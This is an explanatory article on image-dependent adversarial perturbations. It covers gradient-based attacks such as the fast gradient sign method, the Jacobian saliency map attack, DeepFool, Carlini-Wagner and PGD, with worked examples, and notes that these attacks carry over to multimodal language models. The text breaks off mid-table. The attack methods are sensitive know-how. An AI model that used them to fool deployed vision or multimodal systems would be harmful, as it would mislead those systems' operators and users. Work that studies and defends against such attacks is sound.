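# Image-dependent adversarial perturbations: how they are computed, why they beat universal ones, and why small rotations weaken them

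## What is an image-dependent adversarial perturbation?

An image-dependent adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels of one particular picture that makes a computer-vision model misread it. The attacker computes the change for that picture and doesn't expect it to work on others. People usually don't notice the change, so they still see a dog in a photograph that the model labels an ostrich. This is a type of evasion attack, in which the attacker alters a trained model's input but not the model itself. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the official terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model during training.

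### Pictures, scores and margins

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, which run from 0 to 255 or, after division by 255, from 0 to 1. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes AlexNet, the network with which Krizhevsky and colleagues won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest. AlexNet takes pictures 224 pixels high and 224 wide, so each picture is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The order of the list is fixed, so shifting a picture of a dog one pixel to the left moves nearly every value to a different position, though a viewer still sees the same dog.

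A classifier is a function from this list to a list of scores, one for each class (AlexNet has 1,000 classes). The label is the class with the highest score. A last step, the softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which researchers treat as probabilities.

Suppose a model with three classes gives a picture of a dog a score of 5.0 for "dog", 4.2 for "wolf" and 1.0 for "ostrich". The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, here 0.8. The softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.68. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here 0.38. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss over many pictures, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss. If changing the pixels moves "dog" to 4.5 and "wolf" to 4.7, the margin falls to −0.2,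 the loss rises to 0.81, and the model classifies the dog as a wolf.

Loss and margin usually move together, but only the margin determines whether the label is correct. With 1,000 classes, a model can give the correct class a probability of 0.3 and still label the picture correctly, as long as no other class gets more. The attacker needs a score such as the loss or margin because the label stays the same under almost every tiny change, while the scores shift slightly each time, so the attacker can tell whether the attack is making progress.

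### The attack as a problem with a budget

Write x for the picture, y for its correct label and f(x) for the label the model gives it. The perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each number in x. The attacker looks for a δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation and ε is the budget, the largest size allowed. Without a budget the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the dog with a photograph of an ostrich. The values of x + δ must also stay on the pixel scale so that an ordinary image file can store them.

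Researchers mostly measure size in one of two ways. The largest change to any single value is the ℓ∞ norm. The Euclidean length, or ℓ2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A grey picture of three pixels is enough to show that the two can disagree:

| Change to the three pixels | Largest change | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −4, 0) | 4 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 4 | about 6.9 |

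A budget of 4 on the largest change permits the pixel changes (4, 4, 4) and forbids (0, 0, 5). A Euclidean budget of 5 does the reverse. Limiting the largest change lets the attacker alter every pixel, as long as no pixel changes by more than the limit, while a Euclidean limit lets the attacker concentrate the whole change in a few pixels.

On real pictures, the limits on a perturbation's size are small. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) allowed either a largest change of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale (10/255, or about 0.039, on the 0 to 1 scale) or a Euclidean length of 2,000. The average picture in the test set measured about 250 by the first measure and 50,000 by the second, so both limits are about 4 per cent of the picture. However, they are not equivalent. If all 150,528 values of an AlexNet-sized picture change by 10, the Euclidean length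 is about 3,880, nearly twice the Euclidean limit, so a success rate under one limit can't be substituted for a success rate under the other.

Neither norm measures what a person can see. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, point out that a size limit excludes some attacks, such as the adversarial patch, a conspicuous sticker-like pattern in one part of the picture. They offer a broader definition that allows any picture people would still accept as showing the original content. This is closer to what an attacker wants, but nobody can compute what people would accept, while a norm takes one line of code. The vast majority of additive perturbations therefore have a norm limit.

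The attacker can also look for the smallest δ that causes a misreading, instead of trying to cause one within a fixed budget. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, divide image-dependent attacks into these two types and find the search for the smallest change cumbersome and slow. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), was the first to work with a fixed budget. A smallest-change attack gives a distance for each picture, while a fixed-budget attack gives the share of pictures on which it succeeded.

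### One picture or all of them, any wrong label or a chosen one

A universal perturbation solves the same problem with a single δ for all pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who introduced the idea, set two conditions. In the notation used above they are

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and P[f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)] ≥ 1 − q,

where P is the probability over pictures x drawn at random from the population of natural images, and q is the share of pictures on which the attacker puts up with failure. The difference from the image-dependent problem lies in the order of events. There the picture comes first and δ may depend on it, whereas a universal δ is fixed before the picture arrives.

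When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the two, image-dependent perturbations also took more work to apply to a new picture. Each one required a new optimisation with full access to the model, while a universal pattern, once found, only had to be added to the picture. This changed when Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a separate network that produces a perturbation for a given picture within milliseconds. Once the network is trained, the attacker can produce perturbations without access to the attacked model. These perturbations are still image-dependent because δ changes with the picture, regardless of how long it takes to compute.

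Some attacks fall between image-dependent and universal. Akhtar and colleagues list the label-universal attack, which uses one pattern for all pictures of a single class, such as dogs.

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, and a targeted attack aims at one label t that the attacker has chosen beforehand. With the choice between one picture and all of them, this gives the four combinations that Poursaeed and colleagues set out:

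| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Image-dependent | f(x + δ) ≠ y for this x | f(x + δ) = t for this x |
| Universal | f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) for most x | f(x + δ) = t for most x |

They call the targeted universal attack the hardest, since one pattern must make the model give every kind of picture the same label. Akhtar and colleagues remark that an untargeted attack can count as a targeted one whose label is picked at random, but this understates the attacker's freedom to take whichever wrong label is nearest, as "wolf" was in the dog example.

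The success rate is the share of pictures on which the attack reaches its goal. For untargeted attacks, many papers report the fooling ratio, but its definition varies. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count the pictures whose label changes. Akhtar and colleagues count the adversarial pictures that the model labels incorrectly, including any it mislabelled before the attack. AlexNet mislabelled 37.5 per cent of the test pictures from the 2010 ImageNet contest. On that test set, a perturbation of all zeros would score 37.5 per cent by the second definition and zero by the first. The discrepancy shrinks as models become more accurate, and it disappears if the experimenter attacks only pictures that the model labels correctly. Targeted attacks avoid this ambiguity because the usual measure is the share of pictures that receive the label t.

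### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and so calculate exactly how the loss responds to each pixel. Vassilev and colleagues concede that this is a very strong assumption, but explain that it is made to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has at most the model's outputs. In practice, it makes a large difference whether the system returns a score for every class or only the winning label. An attacker who can't even send queries has to compute the perturbation on his own model and hope that it also works on the target. Researchers call this transfer.

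### The discovery

Attacks on classifiers predate deep networks. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion attacks to theoretical work from 1988 and studies of spam filters from 2004. For image recognition, the starting point is *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They tested the common assumption that if a network labels a picture correctly, it gives the same label to every other picture within some very small distance of it.

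For a picture x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the change r of smallest Euclidean length that made the model f label x + r as l, with all pixel values kept between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the label l. They searched for a weight at which the model gave the wrong label while the change stayed small. This worked for every picture and network they tried. In one test, they altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on the 0 to 1 scale, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

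An adversarial perturbation works because of its particular pattern of increases and decreases in pixel values, which random noise almost never comes close to matching. In measurements on handwritten digits, computed changes with an average size of 0.058 reduced the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each to zero on the training digits. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. Even noise of size 1, which left the digits hardly readable to a person, caused errors on only about half of them.

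Classifiers with no hidden layers were fooled by changes of about the same size, 0.062, so depth was not the cause either. A heavy penalty on large weights raised the required change to 0.14, but the classifier then got 20 per cent of unaltered test digits wrong.

Szegedy and colleagues usually get the credit for the discovery, but Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to attack several widely used kinds of classifier in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), the open version of a 2013 paper. Vassilev and colleagues treat the two discoveries as independent.

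### The same attack on today's models

Much current work concerns multimodal models, which take pictures and text together and answer in text. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, explain why attacks on image models also work on these models. An image encoder first turns the picture into a list of features, which the model then combines with the text. Developers often train the encoder beforehand on pictures alone, and it has the weaknesses of ordinary image models. If a perturbed picture misleads the encoder, the error affects everything downstream. The formal problem is the same as above, with a perturbation δ, a norm, a budget ε, and targeted and untargeted versions. But the output is now text, which does not have one correct class and a list of rivals, so the margin no longer has a plain meaning and the attacker works with a loss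 over the whole answer.

Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve image or video inputs. This count reflects where researchers look more than how often the attacks succeed. The evidence on resistance is mixed. Vassilev and colleagues cite several papers in which multimodal models resisted attacks somewhat better, and others in which attacks on all the inputs at once succeeded.

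These definitions leave three questions open. The first is how an attacker can work out each value's effect on the prediction, since testing 150,528 values one at a time would be very slow. The second is why a perturbation made for one image succeeds more often than one made for all images, and how much more often. The third is why a small rotation or shift can restore the correct label, even though it moves the perturbation along with the image and leaves it almost intact.

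## How does an attack work out which pixels influence the prediction?

An attack computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the 150,528 numbers in an AlexNet-sized picture. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss changes when that number changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. The full list of these derivatives is the input gradient, written ∇ₓJ, where J is the loss. The sign of each entry shows whether raising the number (positive) or lowering it (negative) increases the loss, and the size shows how strong the effect is.

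### From the loss back to the pixels

Backpropagation, the method developers use to train networks, finds all these derivatives at once. The attacker could instead change one value at a time, run the model to measure the new loss, and restore the value before changing the next. This would take 150,529 runs, including one for the unaltered picture. If each run took a hundredth of a second, a single picture would take about 25 minutes.

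The attack starts with a forward pass, in which the model computes its layers in order, up to the scores and the loss, and keeps the intermediate results. The backward pass then starts at the loss and computes its derivative with respect to each score. With the cross-entropy loss, this derivative equals the probability of that class, with 1 subtracted for the correct class. For the dog picture from before, the model gave probabilities of 0.681 for "dog", 0.306 for "wolf" and 0.012 for "ostrich". The derivatives are therefore −0.319 for "dog", 0.306 for "wolf" and 0.012 for "ostrich", so the loss rises if the "dog" score falls or the "wolf" score rises.

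The chain rule carries these numbers back through the network by multiplying the derivatives along each path and adding the products. Suppose a unit in the last hidden layer feeds "dog" with a weight of −2 and "wolf" with a weight of 1, and doesn't feed "ostrich". Its derivative is (−0.319 × −2) + (0.306 × 1) = 0.944. If a pixel value feeds this unit with a weight of 0.5, its derivative is 0.944 × 0.5 = 0.472. Brightening the pixel by one of the 255 brightness steps therefore raises the loss by about 0.002. In a real network, a pixel's derivative is the sum over a great many paths. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative, and the paths through such a unit contribute nothing while it is off.

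In training, the chain rule stops at the weights, but an attacker carries it past them to the pixels.

*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of such methods, reports that a full gradient takes less than six times as much computation as running the function once, and typically two to three times as much. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four to five times as a common figure. Neither figure depends on the number of inputs, so for an AlexNet-sized picture, changing one value at a time takes at least 25,000 times as much computation as the backward pass. Even in the survey's test on a function of only 50 variables, the backward method took about twice as long as the function itself, while changing one value at a time took nearly 29 times as long. The backward method needs more memory, because the computer has to store the intermediate results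 until the backward pass reaches them. Changing values one at a time needs only the model's outputs, so attackers who can't read the weights use refined versions of it.

### Why invisible changes add up

A single pixel has a tiny effect, as the 0.002 above suggests. To see how these effects combine, suppose that a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights of either 0.01 or -0.01. On the 0 to 1 scale, the attacker may change each value by at most ε = 1/255, or one brightness step. Changing one value by ε moves the score by 0.01/255, or about 0.00004.

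If every change follows the sign of its weight, all the contributions have the same direction, and together they move the score by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel. The sum of n random plus and minus ones is typically about √n in size, so the score moves by only

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

The aligned perturbation is √150,528 ≈ 388 times as effective, although both change every value by exactly one brightness step and neither is visible.

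The score in this calculation could be the 0.8 margin over "wolf" in the dog example, because a margin between two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The aligned perturbation would then move the margin seven times as far as necessary, and getting just 57 per cent of the signs right would be enough to close it. Random signs would need to produce a deviation more than 50 times the typical size, which is why random noise did so little harm in the experiments on handwritten digits described earlier.

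*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* generalizes this argument to a linear model with n inputs and an average weight size of m, where the aligned perturbation moves the score by ε·m·n. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the total effect grows with n if m stays the same. If a model for larger pictures had proportionally smaller weights, the total effect would stay the same. The formula therefore shows that a linear model with many inputs can be vulnerable, but not that larger pictures are always easier to attack.

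### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network isn't a weighted sum, but close to any given picture it behaves approximately like one, with the entries of the input gradient as the weights. If gᵢ is the derivative for value i and δᵢ is the change to it, then

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ.

The attacker wants the largest possible sum, with every δᵢ between −ε and ε. Since the choice for one value doesn't restrict the choice for any other, each term can be made as large as possible separately. The best change is +ε where the derivative is positive and −ε where it is negative:

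δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

The fast gradient sign method changes each pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of gᵢ, the gradient of the loss with respect to that pixel. Under the linear approximation, this raises the loss by ε Σ|gᵢ|. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label computes the gradient of the loss for that label and steps in the opposite direction, to lower that loss.

The formula uses only the signs of the derivatives. A pixel with a hundred times the influence of its neighbour gets a change of the same size, because under a per-pixel limit the attacker gains nothing by changing the weaker pixel less. Under a Euclidean limit, the step is instead proportional to the gradient itself. For a picture of three values with derivatives 3, −1 and 0.5, and ε = 1, the sign step is (1, −1, 1) and raises the loss by 4.5. A step of the same Euclidean length along the gradient is (1.62, −0.54,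 0.27). It raises the loss by about 5.5 but exceeds the per-pixel limit at the first value.

For a linear classifier that separates two classes, the sign step is exactly the most damaging change the limit allows. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested such a classifier on handwritten 3s and 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent at ε = 0.25. On all ten digits with the same ε, the error rate was 99.9 per cent for a classifier without hidden layers and 89.4 per cent for a deep network. The deep network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6 per cent. A change of a quarter of the brightness scale is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because they are almost purely black and white.

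The budget can be much smaller for photographs. The paper shows a picture that GoogLeNet, the winner of the 2014 ImageNet contest, mislabelled after each value was changed by about one brightness step. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks, still opens with an example of this method, applied to the network VGG-19 at ε = 4/255. Both are single examples, so they don't show how often the method succeeds.

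### Where the linear approximation fails

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* concludes that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. In support, it shows that a deep network's ten class scores change in nearly straight pieces as ε grows along the sign direction. It also tests a network of radial basis units, which respond strongly only near one point and are far from linear. This network mislabelled 55.4 per cent of the altered digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2 per cent. The comparison is suggestive, but this kind of network is also a poor classifier, with an average confidence of just 60.6 per cent on unaltered digits.

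But these nearly straight pieces meet at bends. Changing many pixels can switch hidden units on or off, and each switch alters the derivatives the attacker used to choose the signs. The gradient is exact only for the unaltered picture, so it becomes a less reliable guide the further the attacker moves from that picture.

Forecasts based on the gradient can be badly wrong, even for a very small network. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network with two inputs to compute the logical AND, so its output should be near 1 only if both inputs are. The output is 0.11 at the input (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43), so the average slope between them is 14. At (1, 0), the slope is close to zero. An attacker who computed the gradient there would conclude that changing the second input has hardly any effect, although raising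 it to 0.43 reverses the answer. On the steep part, the gradient gives too large an estimate. With a slope of 14, a change of 0.1 should raise the output by 1.4, but the output can't exceed 1.

Very confident models also cause a numerical problem. As the probability of the correct class approaches 1, the derivatives at the start of the backward pass approach zero, and all the later ones shrink in proportion. The sign method still works when the derivatives are tiny, because it uses only their signs, but it fails once the computer rounds them to exactly zero. Using the gradient of the scores instead of the loss avoids this problem. Attacks usually handle the bends by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each.

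### Influence and explanation

Researchers also use the input gradient to explain predictions, which can give the impression that an attack targets the parts of a picture that matter to a person. The gradient does contain information about where the object is. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of a class score with one backward pass and made a heat map from the largest absolute derivative among each pixel's three colour values. They expected the pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, whose system, unlike theirs, had used object locations in training.

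However, a heat map of this kind leaves out the signs, which the attacker needs most. Without them, the attacker knows which values to change but not in which direction. In the linear example, the directions made a 388-fold difference.

A pixel can also be important to the prediction when its derivative is small. In the AND network, the output at (1, 0.43) is already 0.95, so at (1, 1) it has almost no room left to rise and the slope is close to zero. Yet setting the second input to 0 reverses the answer. The gradient measures the effect of a small change to this picture, while someone who wants an explanation usually wants to know what would happen if part of the picture were missing.

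Gradients also often look like noise. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, calls raw gradient maps noisy and presents Grad-CAM as an alternative. Grad-CAM works on the features in a late layer of the network, averages the gradients over each feature map and produces a coarse heat map. The heat map is easier to read, but it has no separate value for each pixel, so it would be of little use for computing a perturbation. Linear classifiers can produce noisy-looking patterns too. In the test on 3s and 7s, the linear classifier's best perturbation was the pattern of signs of its weights, and people could not easily see what it had to do with either digit.

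### Changing only the most influential pixels

The fast gradient sign method changes almost every pixel slightly. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, by Papernot and colleagues, instead changes a few pixels as much as possible. It limits how many pixels change, but not how much each one changes.

The attack needs more than one gradient, so it uses the Jacobian, a table with a row for each class and a column for each pixel. Each row is the gradient of one class's score with respect to the pixels. For 28 × 28 pictures of handwritten digits, the table has 10 rows and 784 columns. Papernot and colleagues compute it from the first layer forwards, call it the "forward derivative", and describe it as much more powerful than the gradients in earlier attacks. The advantage comes from having a row for every class, since working backwards would give the same table. According to *Automatic differentiation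 in machine learning*, working forwards takes one pass per input and working backwards takes one per output, so this table would take 784 passes forwards or 10 backwards.

To make the model choose a label t, the attacker gives each pixel i the value

S(i) = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ × |Σ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|, with the sum over all classes j other than t.

Here Fⱼ is the score of class j. The first factor is the pixel's effect on the target's score, and the second is its effect on the sum of the other scores. S(i) is zero if brightening the pixel would lower the target's score or raise that sum.

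Very few pixels pass both conditions, so the attack considers them in pairs and adds up their effects first. Papernot and colleagues give this example (the last column follows from their rule):

| | Effect on the target's score | Effect on the sum of the other scores | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

The attack sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes the Jacobian for the altered picture and looks for the next pair. It stops when the model assigns the label t or when it reaches the limit on altered pixels. The scores come from the layer before the softmax because Papernot and colleagues found that the softmax produces extreme derivatives. Using probabilities from the softmax would also make half of the rule redundant, since the other classes together lose whatever probability the target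 gains.

The attack succeeded in 97.1 per cent of 270,000 attempts on LeNet, an early network for reading digits. The attempts covered all nine wrong labels for each of 30,000 digits. A successful attack altered 4.02 per cent of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784, and took less than a second. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked in only 64.7 per cent of attempts.

Papernot and colleagues also claim that people can't perceive the changes, but their experiment tested only whether people could read the digits. Participants read 90 per cent correctly as long as no more than about 14 per cent of the pixels were different, against 95.3 per cent for unaltered digits. They could have read the digits correctly and still noticed the changed pixels, which were at full brightness on a black background. A computer can easily detect the changes, because the squared differences between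 neighbouring pixels always added up to more in the altered digits than in the originals.

According to the paper, there is no reason why the attack should do worse on larger networks, but the search for pairs of pixels is an obstacle. An image of a digit has about 307,000 pairs, while a picture with 150,528 values has 11.3 billion, and the attack repeats the search in every round.

### Ranking patterns instead of pixels

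RisingAttacK, a more recent white-box attack, also starts from the Jacobian, but it ranks patterns that cover the whole picture. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, designed it for a harder goal than a single wrong label. The attacker chooses K labels, and the attack must make the model rank them highest, in the chosen order. With K = 3, for example, the attack might have to make the model rank "car" first, "tree" second and "table" third for a picture of a dog.

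In each round, the attack replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image. It writes the desired order as conditions that each require one score to exceed the next. To limit the number of conditions, it keeps the scores of the K targets and the 5K strongest rivals and merges the rest into one number. For a single target, this reduces 1,000 scores to seven, with six gaps between them. The gradient of each gap with respect to the input pixels forms one row of a matrix.

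The singular value decomposition, a standard operation, splits this matrix into perpendicular patterns of pixel changes. Each pattern has a singular value, which measures how strongly a change of fixed length along it moves the gaps. Changes perpendicular to all of these patterns have no effect on the gaps in the linear approximation, so the attack can ignore them. It looks for the weighted sum of the patterns that meets the conditions with the smallest Euclidean length. With one gap, this would be a step along the gradient of that gap, as in the three-value example under a Euclidean limit.

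A few pixels tend to receive disproportionately large changes, which Paniagua and colleagues suspect is because the linear approximation is inaccurate there. They cap the largest 0.5 per cent of the changes at the size of the next largest. Their derivation also applies a rotation to both sides of a set of inequalities, which doesn't in general preserve them, so the problem the attack solves isn't exactly the original one. The reported success rates don't depend on this step, because they come from the real network's output for the altered pictures.

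Paniagua and colleagues attacked four ImageNet classifiers: the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and the vision transformers ViT-B and DEiT-B. They used 1,000 pictures that all four label correctly, with five random target lists for each list length. The comparison is with QuadAttacK, an earlier method from the same group that first looks for a suitable change in the network's internal features and then carries it back to the pixels. With 60 rounds per picture, the averages were as follows, with RisingAttacK first in each pair:

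| Model | Success, one target | Euclidean length, one target | Success, 30 targets in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.9% / 100.0% | 0.61 / 1.44 | 66.4% / 20.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 100.0% / 100.0% | 0.70 / 1.52 | 40.7% / 0% |
| ViT-B | 93.9% / 100.0% | 0.44 / 1.57 | 95.3% / 32.7% |
| DEiT-B | 97.9% / 100.0% | 0.33 / 1.39 | 51.5% / 6.4% |

For a single target, RisingAttacK's perturbations have less than half the Euclidean length of QuadAttacK's, but it succeeds slightly less often on the two transformers. Its success rate is clearly higher with long lists of targets. The paper's claim that RisingAttacK consistently surpasses QuadAttacK rests on a combined measure, the ratio of the success rates multiplied by the average ratio of the perturbation sizes. RisingAttacK also scores better on this measure with five targets on ViT-B, even though it succeeded on 57.1 per cent of attempts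 and QuadAttacK on 99.8 per cent. The sizes are averaged over successful attempts only, so a method that fails on difficult pictures can appear to need only small perturbations.

The 57.1 per cent is also odd because the attack reached 95.3 per cent with 30 targets on the same model. Each shorter list is the start of the longer ones, so a perturbation that produces all 30 labels in order also produces the first five. Suitable perturbations must therefore have existed for most of the pictures on which the attack failed, but it didn't find them within 60 rounds.

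NC State's press release, *New Attack Can Make AI ‘See’ Whatever You Want*, says the attack aims to make the fewest changes to an image, and that the program first identifies the image's visual features and then the most important among them. This description sounds like the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, but it doesn't fit the paper's numbers. For one target on ResNet-50, the average Euclidean length is 0.61 and the absolute changes add up to 166. (These two columns appear to be swapped in the paper's tables, since a Euclidean length can't exceed the sum of the absolute changes.) A perturbation with these measurements must alter at least 73,000 of the 150,528 values. The change to each value is small, at most 0.0064 on average, or less than two brightness steps. The release also claims that the attack works on all of the most widely used vision systems, but the evidence for this is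 the four classifiers in the table.

Computing the Jacobian is slow for long lists of targets, because each score the attack keeps needs its own backward pass. On ViT-B, RisingAttacK took 1.3 seconds per image for one target and 43 seconds for 30, while QuadAttacK took about 5 seconds for 30.

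## How are those influences turned into a perturbation for one image?

Most attacks take several steps and recompute the input gradient after each one. They use the gradient differently depending on whether the goal is to find the smallest change that causes an error or to get the greatest effect from a change of limited size.

A model with two pixels is enough to show how both kinds work. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels, each between −1 and 1, and suppose that the margin is

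1 − 2a − b + 3ab.

The unaltered picture is the point (0, 0), where the margin is 1. The gradient of the margin is (−2 + 3b, −1 + 3a), which is (−2, −1) at the start. Raising either pixel alone therefore lowers the margin, but raising both also adds the positive term 3ab, which counteracts the decrease.

### The smallest change that causes an error

In symbols, the weighted sum that Szegedy and colleagues minimised is

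c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

where r is the change and l is the label the attacker wants. Their optimiser, L-BFGS, estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. The constant c is the price of changing the picture. If it is too high, the optimiser hardly touches the picture and the label stays the same. If it is too low, the change is larger than necessary. The attack therefore repeats the whole optimisation with different values of c. (The paper describes a search for the smallest c that works, but in this formula the largest one that works gives the smallest change.) The result would be exact if the loss were convex, with no separate dips in which the optimiser could get stuck. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the result is an approximation.

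DeepFool replaces this search with a distance formula. In a linear model, the pictures on which two classes have equal scores form a flat surface, the decision boundary, and the shortest way to a flat surface is perpendicular to it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply this to the linear approximation of a network. For each rival class k, let gₖ be the lead of the current label's score over the score of k, and let wₖ be the gradient of k's score minus the gradient of the current label's score. The distance to the boundary with k is then approximately

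dₖ = gₖ / ‖wₖ‖,

and the shortest step that reaches it is

r = (gₖ / ‖wₖ‖²) · wₖ.

DeepFool takes this step for the class with the smallest distance, recomputes the scores and gradients, and repeats until the label changes. It then multiplies the total change by 1.02, because the steps can converge on the boundary without crossing it.

The nearest class may not have the second-highest score. In the dog example, "dog" leads "wolf" by 0.8 and "ostrich" by 4.0. If the gradient differences had lengths of 0.5 for "wolf" and 4 for "ostrich", the distances would be 1.6 and 1.0, so DeepFool would step towards "ostrich".

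In the two-pixel model, the first step goes to (0.4, 0.2), where the linear approximation predicts a margin of zero but the real margin is 0.24. The second step reaches about (0.57, 0.18), where the margin is just below zero. The total change has a Euclidean length of 0.59. Raising the first pixel to 0.48 and lowering the second by 0.09 would achieve the same result with a length of about 0.49. DeepFool misses this shorter change because its first step follows the gradient at the starting point, where raising the second pixel lowers the margin. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and may not find the smallest change.

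DeepFool was much faster than L-BFGS and found slightly smaller changes. On one network for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per picture and L-BFGS took more than 50. The average change was 2.3 per cent of the picture's Euclidean length with DeepFool and 2.4 per cent with L-BFGS. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool needed 0.19 per cent, against 4.7 per cent for the fast gradient sign method. The GoogLeNet comparison favours DeepFool because the sign method used a single ε for all pictures, large enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of them, and its steps suit a per-pixel limit better than a Euclidean one.

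Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to a weighted sum but changed the loss. Their attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(Z − Zₜ, 0),

where Zₜ is the score of the target label before the softmax and Z is the highest score of any other class. The second term is positive while another class leads and zero once the target has caught up, so after that the optimiser only has a reason to shrink the perturbation. An attacker who wants a more confident error can replace the 0 with a negative number, and the optimiser then keeps going until the target leads by that amount.

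Here c multiplies the loss instead of the size, so a larger c gives more weight to changing the classification relative to keeping the perturbation small. In the linear approximation of the two-pixel model, 1 − 2a − b, setting c to 0.2 puts the minimum at (0.2, 0.1), where the margin is still 0.5. Raising c to 0.4 moves the minimum to (0.4, 0.2), exactly on the boundary. The right value for a real network isn't known in advance, so the attack finds it by binary search. When Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions, they tried 20 values of c per picture and ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each.

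The comparison covered seven loss functions on handwritten digits. For randomly chosen targets, cross-entropy always succeeded but needed changes about 25 per cent larger than the score difference did. The paper calls cross-entropy the worst of the seven, but in its own table three losses that used softmax probabilities directly failed on roughly half of these targets. The paper's explanation is that the gradient of a probability-based loss is tiny near the original picture and much larger near the boundary, growing in one measurement from 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻¹. A c large enough for the attack to start changing the picture is then about 500,000 times too large near the boundary. Score differences change at a much steadier rate, so a single c works throughout.

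Carlini and Wagner keep the pixel values valid by writing each altered value as ½(tanh w + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and optimising w instead of the pixel. They then round the finished picture to whole brightness steps. Rounding can spoil the attack when the changes are this small, and if it does, they repair the attack by changing one value at a time.

They tested the attack on 1,000 pictures that Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, labelled correctly. For untargeted attacks, the perturbation's average Euclidean length was 0.32, against 0.91 for DeepFool, and both methods always succeeded. Another version of the attack limits the number of altered pixels. It starts by allowing every pixel to change, then excludes the least useful ones. On average, it needed to change 48 of the 89,401 pixels. The Euclidean attack is typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks,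 but takes no more than a few minutes per picture.

### The greatest effect within a budget

With a fixed budget, the attacker doesn't have to weigh size against loss. Any change within the limit is acceptable, so the attack only has to raise the loss and stay inside. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
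3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the sign of its derivative.
4. Clip the result: return any value that has moved more than ε to the limit, and any value outside the pixel scale to the end of the scale.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then restart from another random point and keep the best result.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to the formula

xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ))).

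The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε from the original picture. If the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean length, step 3 follows the gradient itself rather than its sign, and step 4 scales the perturbation down to length ε if it is longer than that.

The two-pixel model shows what the repetition achieves. To lower the margin, the attacker moves against the signs of its gradient, which at (0, 0) means raising both pixels. One full step leads to (1, 1), where the margin is 1 − 2 − 1 + 3 = 1, exactly what it was before. Steps of 0.5 lead elsewhere:

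| Point | Margin | Gradient of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | (−2, −1) |
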